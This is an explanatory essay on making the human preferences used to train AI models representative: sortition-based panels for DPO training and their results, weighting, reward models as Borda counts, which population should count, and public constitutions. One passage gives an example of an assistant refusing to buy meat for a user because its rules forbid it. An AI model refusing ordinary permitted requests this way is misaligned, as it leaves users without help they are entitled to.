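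The simulation's conditions favored weighting. Raters differed systematically only in whether they were lenient or strict, the researchers knew which were which, and they removed strict raters' labels at random, so the remaining labels resembled the removed ones. With real raters, a developer has to guess which traits matter, find population figures for them, and trust people to describe themselves truthfully. The experiment shows that training can use correct weights effectively, but a developer's weights may be wrong.

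### Drawing a panel from the pool

A developer can also correct a pool by lottery. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applies the method for filling seats in a citizens' assembly to people who have already rated AI answers. In the paper's first version, from February 2026, the researchers called this Democratic Preference Optimization.

The pool consisted of the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable ratings. Quotas required each panel to match American adults on seven attributes. LEXIMIN, an algorithm that makes people's chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow, then produced a lottery over panels of 145 people. The lottery gives each rater i a chance of selection, π_i, and these chances add up to 145.

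The researchers used the lottery in two ways. Hard Panel draws one panel and trains a model only on its members' ratings. Soft Panel keeps everyone's ratings and weights each person by π_i.

Both use direct preference optimization, a training method that needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model so that, compared with a frozen copy of the original, the answer a rater chose becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each pair of answers produces a loss, which is lower the more strongly the model has moved toward the rater's choice. Let L_i be the average loss over all of rater i's pairs, so that people who rated many pairs have no more influence than people who rated few. For a panel of k people, training tries to minimise

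Hard Panel objective = (1/k) × sum of L_i over the panel's members

Soft Panel objective = (1/k) × sum of π_i × L_i over all raters

Averaged over many runs of the lottery, the Hard Panel objective equals the Soft Panel objective. The proof starts with the Hard Panel objective written as a sum over all raters, with each L_i multiplied by 1 if rater i is on the panel and by 0 if not. Over many draws, this multiplier averages π_i, the rater's chance of being on the panel. Replacing the multiplier with π_i gives the Soft Panel objective.

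Soft Panel closely resembles post-stratification. Suppose a developer draws a panel of 35 graduates and 65 non-graduates from the pool of 800 graduates and 200 non-graduates. A graduate's chance of selection is 35/800, or 0.044, and a non-graduate's is 65/200, or 0.325. A non-graduate is therefore 7.4 times as likely to be chosen, the same ratio as between the earlier weights. With quotas on several attributes, the chances are harder to calculate, but they are still higher for the kinds of people who are underrepresented in the pool.

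#### The experiment

The researchers trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Besides Hard Panel and Soft Panel, they trained one copy on the full pool without weighting and one on 230 people from PRISM's census-matched US sample. They left a fifth copy unchanged.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles in the constitution that Americans had helped write for *Collective Constitutional AI*. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question against the principle. It did this five times per question, with the answers in random order, for a total of 15,000 rankings.

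| Model | Raters | Pairs of answers | Average number of the other four models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US census-matched sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394, weighted | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| Untrained | none | none | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, Hard Panel beat the full pool 61.8% of the time and the US sample 57.6% of the time. Soft Panel beat the full pool 52.0% of the time. The order was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with models of one billion and three billion parameters.

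#### Whether representativeness explains the gain

Hard Panel's much larger gain probably comes from something other than the make-up of its raters. Soft Panel aims at the same balance and uses far more people, so it should have done about as well or better if make-up were all that mattered. In the education example, the largest panel with the right shares would have 308 people (all 200 non-graduates and 108 graduates), while weighting the whole pool is equivalent to a panel of 441.

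Repetition is one possible explanation for why the trained models with fewer pairs did better in the table. All the trained models went through 3,538 training steps, which covered the full pool's pairs twice, the US sample's about 12 times and the panel's about 20 times. Going over the same pairs repeatedly may have taught a model with no earlier instruction training more about how to write a good answer in general.

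The researchers also checked whether the models trained on small datasets did better simply because training had changed them more. Hard Panel's parameters had moved about 15% further from their starting values than the full-pool model's, and the US sample's about 21% further. They retrained both models with fewer steps until the amount of change matched. The order stayed the same, and Hard Panel's lead over the US sample in the average number of models beaten fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. The amount of change therefore doesn't explain the result, but repetition might, because the retrained Hard Panel had still been trained on each pair about 12 times.

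Luck could also explain the result, because the researchers drew only one panel. The confidence interval around the 61.8%, from 60.2% to 63.4%, reflects variation in the judge's rankings, not in who was on the panel. A different 145 people might have produced a much better or worse model. Getting the same order with three sizes of model is weak evidence against luck if all three learned from the same panel. No model learned from 145 people drawn at random without quotas, a comparison that would have separated the effect of the quotas from the effect of a small dataset.

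The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the UK. The researchers recruited from PRISM's whole pool to have enough people to choose from, so a place meant for an American of a certain age and religion could go to a similar person in another country. This panel beat a sample of actual Americans, which is hard to explain if its advantage came from representing Americans better.

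Soft Panel's comparison with the full pool is better controlled, because both models trained on the same pairs for the same number of steps. But Soft Panel averaged each person's pairs before applying weights, while the two unweighted baselines appear to have counted every pair equally. Some of Soft Panel's two-point lead may therefore come from limiting the influence of the most active raters, which a developer can do without knowing anyone's background.

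How the researchers scaled the weights in training may have held Soft Panel back. Models learn from small batches of pairs, and they divided each pair's weight by the total weight in its batch instead of the total for the whole dataset. If a batch held a single pair, its weight would cancel out. With batches of about 32 pairs, the effect is small. In the education example, non-graduates would have about 63% of the influence instead of 65%.

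These percentages all come from an AI judge, GPT-5.2. Its rankings usually matched its earlier ones, but that doesn't show that American adults would agree with them. It also slightly favoured longer answers, which won 53.7% of comparisons with shorter ones. This preference is too weak to explain Hard Panel's lead, and it could explain Soft Panel's only if Soft Panel's answers were longer than the full pool's in roughly three-quarters of the comparisons.

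The constitution is also an odd test of how a model handles contested questions, because it contains principles that had broad public support. A model can follow those principles well and still favour one side of the debate on assisted dying.

#### What the later version adds

The retitled version of the paper tests other panel sizes, other weighting methods and a second preference dataset. It concludes that correction by lottery is useful but "dataset-dependent". Hard Panel still gives the best result on PRISM, while Soft Panel is more competitive when drawing a panel means discarding much higher-quality data.

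Hard Panel used about a tenth of PRISM's pairs. This does little harm if the remaining pairs are just as informative and repeated training makes up for their smaller number. But if the discarded raters were more careful than the chosen ones, the model loses what it could have learned from them. Quotas on age or religion don't measure how careful raters are, so a developer would have to compare weighting and lottery on its own data, preferably with several panels and with people from the target population as judges.

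## The argument for representative raters, premise by premise

The argument for having representative raters judge contested questions has three premises:

1. On contested questions, the reference standard should express the preferences of a target population.
2. Convenience pools misstate those preferences.
3. A representative sample states them more accurately, at an acceptable cost.

If all three premises hold, developers should send contested questions to representative raters. Measurements can, in principle, test premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 is a claim about what developers ought to do, so no survey can settle it.

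### Why a population's preferences should count

Reasonable people disagree about values, so a developer can't justify a model's rules by proving them correct. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, describe this as a gap that democratic methods try to fill. If the people affected by the rules help to choose them, the rules have a political justification even without that proof. Kirk and colleagues consider it dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgments that affect a whole society. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, expect broader input to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to reduce the risk of missing something important.

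This argument is stronger when users have less choice. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. The refusal coerces the user only if they can't easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop themselves. The argument is strongest when a state or an employer makes everyone use one model. Competition weakens it only if the competing models differ, and almost all of the 21 models Zhang and colleagues tested leaned toward the same values.

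### When the majority is wrong

A representative sample can prefer an unjust answer. In Pew surveys from 2025, 5% of Germans, 39% of Americans, 93% of Indonesians and 96% of Nigerians considered homosexuality morally wrong (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026, *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*). A perfectly representative sample of Indonesian adults might well choose an answer that condemns gay people.

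Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic defence of majority voting, doesn't help the argument for representative raters. If 101 people judge independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance, and adding voters then lowers that figure further. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer to find. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this assumption fits badly with a case for democracy that starts from doubt about whether moral questions have correct answers.

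Kirk and colleagues would limit raters to choosing among answers that stay close to existing legal systems and to the values that human rights law protects. But legal systems conflict. Nigerian law punishes gay sex, while German law protects gay people from discrimination. A developer who puts international human rights law above national law has already decided whose principles to follow.

Crowdwork pools also have majorities, and nothing about how the pools form makes those majorities more just. The objection is therefore a reason to limit the power of all raters, not to prefer convenience pools to representative samples.

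### When a question calls for expertise

Steingrüber and Baum divide a moral judgment into three tasks: finding the considerations that matter, deciding how much each weighs, and combining them into a verdict. Experts are clearly better at finding the considerations. A palliative-care doctor knows which safeguards an assisted-dying law can include and how they work. It is much less clear that the doctor is better at weighing a patient's right to decide against the risk of pressure on disabled people.

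Defenders of expert judgment can reply that experts who disagree about ethics could score each option under several moral theories, weight each theory by how plausible it seems, and choose the option with the highest total. This is a systematic way to act under uncertainty, but someone still has to set the weights, and people with different values will set them differently.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that mixing the two approaches may work best for some uses. For example, experts could add considerations that the public overlooked and leave the weighing to the public.

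### When an average hides a minority

Even a perfect sample doesn't determine the standard, because the developer still has to combine the ratings. Consider three answers on assisted dying. A stresses the patient's right to decide, B stresses the risks to vulnerable people, and C gives both equal space. In a representative sample, 51% rank them A, C, B, and 49% rank them C, B, A:

| Answer | Preferred to the other two by | Average | Majorities won |
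|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% (over B), 51% (over C) | 51% | 2 |
| B | 49% (over A), 0% (over C) | 24.5% | 0 |
| C | 49% (over A), 100% (over B) | 74.5% | 1 |

A standard reward model gives C the highest score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under ideal conditions such a model ranks answers by the averages in the table, a voting rule called the Borda count. This is because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average equal its actual average, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. But many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, and then A wins because it beats both other answers.

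The Borda count favours answers that few people strongly dislike, which can protect a minority. Critics object that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

A group outnumbered on many questions can still lose more often than its size would suggest. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a proposal for how self-driving cars should act when an accident is unavoidable. The proposal represents each person's values as a list of weights, such as how much to favour pedestrians over passengers, and averages the lists. In a simplified model with two groups, a minority of 30% gets its way in fewer than 30% of the cases on which the groups disagree. By the paper's formula, the share is about 26% if the groups agree on half of all cases, and about 13% if they agree on only a sixth. If both groups misstate their values to gain influence, the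 majority wins every dispute whenever the outcome is stable. Reward models pool choices instead of averaging lists of weights, so these percentages don't apply to them directly.

#### Reporting the spread and oversampling

A developer can publish each group's ratings next to the overall result, but small groups then need extra raters. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about 10 people in a sample of 1,000, which gives a margin of error of 31 percentage points. With 200 people from that group, the margin falls to 7 points. Weighting keeps the extra raters from giving the group more influence on the overall result.

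Results for groups can mislead if the comparison is wrong. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark based on public comments about proposed US regulations, measures how well the points that AI models raise match those of groups such as industry, labour and individual citizens. In an earlier version, the models seemed to match labour's comments two to four times as often as its share of comments would predict. But labour's comments were concentrated in small consultations, where any comment was more likely to be matched. Randomly shuffling the group labels within each consultation still gave labour 2.75 times its share. The corrected figure for GPT-4o mini was 0.94 (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.25), so there was no sign that it favoured labour.

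Publishing the spread leaves open what a model should say. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing several answers that together represent the raters and presenting them as a list. This could work for a question about assisted dying, but not when a model must either carry out a request or refuse it.

### Which population should count

Conitzer and colleagues start with all the people an AI system will affect. A developer can't ask them all, so the researchers suggest consulting a representative subset, letting people elect representatives, or letting each person delegate their say to someone they trust.

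The people an answer affects are the fairest population in principle, but they are hard to define. An answer on assisted dying may affect patients, disabled people, doctors and relatives, and no list of these people exists. A model's users are much easier to find, but counting only them would leave out, for instance, an elderly patient whose children ask a chatbot for advice. A country's adults share laws and institutions, and organisers have census figures and address lists for them, but most large models serve many countries. Counting everyone in the world would avoid favouring any country, though the most populous countries would dominate.

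*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses a possible compromise based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may use AI as they wish unless they harm others. Users' preferences could then set the standard for private matters, and the preferences of everyone affected could set the standard for other matters. People would still disagree about what counts as harm.

#### A question with opposite majorities

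The choice of population can reverse the result. Evans and colleagues report how many people in each country consider using marijuana morally wrong. Here are their figures for four large countries, with rough adult populations added:

| Country | Adults | Consider it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 260 million | 23% |
| Brazil | 160 million | 63% |
| India | 1,000 million | 81% |
| Indonesia | 200 million | 91% |
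| All four, weighted by population | 1,620 million | 71% |

Suppose an American asks a chatbot whether smoking marijuana at weekends is wrong. One answer treats it as a personal choice and describes the health risks, while the other calls it wrong. If raters choose according to their own moral views, 77% of an American sample will prefer the permissive answer, and a reward model will score it 1.2 higher. In a sample of all four countries, 71% will prefer the disapproving answer, which will score 0.9 higher. India alone doesn't cause this reversal, because 64.5% still prefer the disapproving answer when each country has equal weight.

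The surveys covered only four countries, not including China, so their results may not hold worldwide. Americans also answered as members of Pew's panel, with the wording "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable", while interviewers questioned people face to face in the other three countries. These differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 to 68 points.

Both samples could be perfectly accurate, so better sampling can't decide between them. The American has a good case for the national standard, since people in Indonesia have little stake in how she spends her weekend. By the same reasoning, Indonesians should have an Indonesian standard. Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate systems for different countries, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends many AI systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for that system. But an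 Indonesian standard would also apply to gay Indonesians, whom a global standard with human rights limits might protect.

The conflict may be smaller for answers than for morals, because a majority in each of the four countries might accept an answer that explains why people disagree about marijuana.

### What would rescue a convenience pool

The claim that convenience pools misstate the population's preferences is false for any question on which the pool and the population agree. The developer would have to show that they agree on the question at hand. For a reward model, the pool must match the population in the share of people who prefer each answer, as well as in which answer the majority prefers.

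### Cost, speed and skill

Ratings from a representative sample cost more, but cheap ratings are poor value if they are biased. At the prices used earlier, $6 per rating from a probability panel and 50 cents from a crowdwork pool, $2,400 buys 400 panel ratings or 4,800 pool ratings of one pair of answers. The typical random error on an evenly divided question is 2.5 percentage points for the panel and 0.7 for the pool. The total error is

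total error = √(bias² + random error²)

If the panel has no bias, it is more accurate than the pool once the pool's bias exceeds 2.4 points. If the panel's bias is 2.6 points, the average error that Mercer and Lau found for probability panels, that threshold rises to about 3.5 points. When one answer is far ahead, errors of this size won't change the winner, so the developer could use the cheaper pool and save the panel for close questions.

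Panels are also slow to use repeatedly. Pew's members take fewer than two surveys a month, but a developer may want ratings of a new version of a model every few days.

Long tasks make the comparison worse for the panel. *DxHF* (2025) notes that a rater has to read both answers and understand the whole conversation that led to them. If that takes ten minutes instead of two, each panel rating costs $30 at the same rate, and $2,400 buys only 80. The random error rises to 5.6 points. Some people will also skim or give up, which can bias the sample again.

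#### The case for expert raters

Trained raters can judge qualities that other people miss. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers' ratings of empathy in messages with experts' ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 across aspects of empathy, with a median of 0.33. Crowdworkers gave higher ratings than experts, possibly because they judged the writer's apparent intent instead of the message itself.

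This is good evidence for using experts to check whether an answer follows an established method. It doesn't show that experts should decide contested questions, because the study took their ratings as the standard and counted every difference as the crowd's error. A grieving person may have good reasons to prefer a message that experts mark down.

Expert panels can also be drawn from a narrow group. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) recruited experts from the researchers' professional network and a partner organisation, and acknowledges that they were mostly Western, educated and from rich countries. Conitzer and colleagues raise the possibility of giving experienced raters more weight. On a contested question, that would favour those raters' values as well as their skill. A developer could avoid this by having experts remove inaccurate answers before representative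 raters choose among the rest.

### Letting a selected public choose the rules

Other proposals would have the public choose a model's rules instead of rating its answers. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) argues that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 makes the company's intentions transparent but gives the public no authority over them. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution that overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Under Abiri's plan, "Public Constitutional AI", the public would help draft the documents that govern training.

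A constitution of this kind would also govern the model for users who rejected some or all of its principles, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out. Organisers could keep only principles that nearly everyone accepts, but Steingrüber and Baum warn that these may be too few to regulate a model.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a constitution for models that a state builds for its own people. A deliberative committee would repeatedly draft, test and revise it with input from citizens. In the paper's test, the constitution remained stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75% of the committee's seats. But a lottery among those citizens would on average give people acting in good faith only half the seats. To reach 75%, someone would have to screen the members, and could use that power to exclude opponents.

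Neither plan gives companies a strong reason to comply. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that major developers have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes government contracts as the incentive. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. It would choose three constitutions, and only models trained on one of them would qualify for federal contracts. Companies could still train other models differently. Three constitutions would also leave more room for disagreement than a single public one.

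Frazier's council would select from constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. Experts from government and industry would prepare the council's briefing, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would assess the constitutions and probably help vet the briefing. The companies and officials whom the council is meant to oversee could therefore shape both its options and what it knows about them. If all the constitutions took a similar line on contested questions, even a perfectly representative council could not choose a different one. Later councils could amend the constitutions, which would reduce this problem. The first council could be given the same power, and critics of the industry could write part of the briefing.
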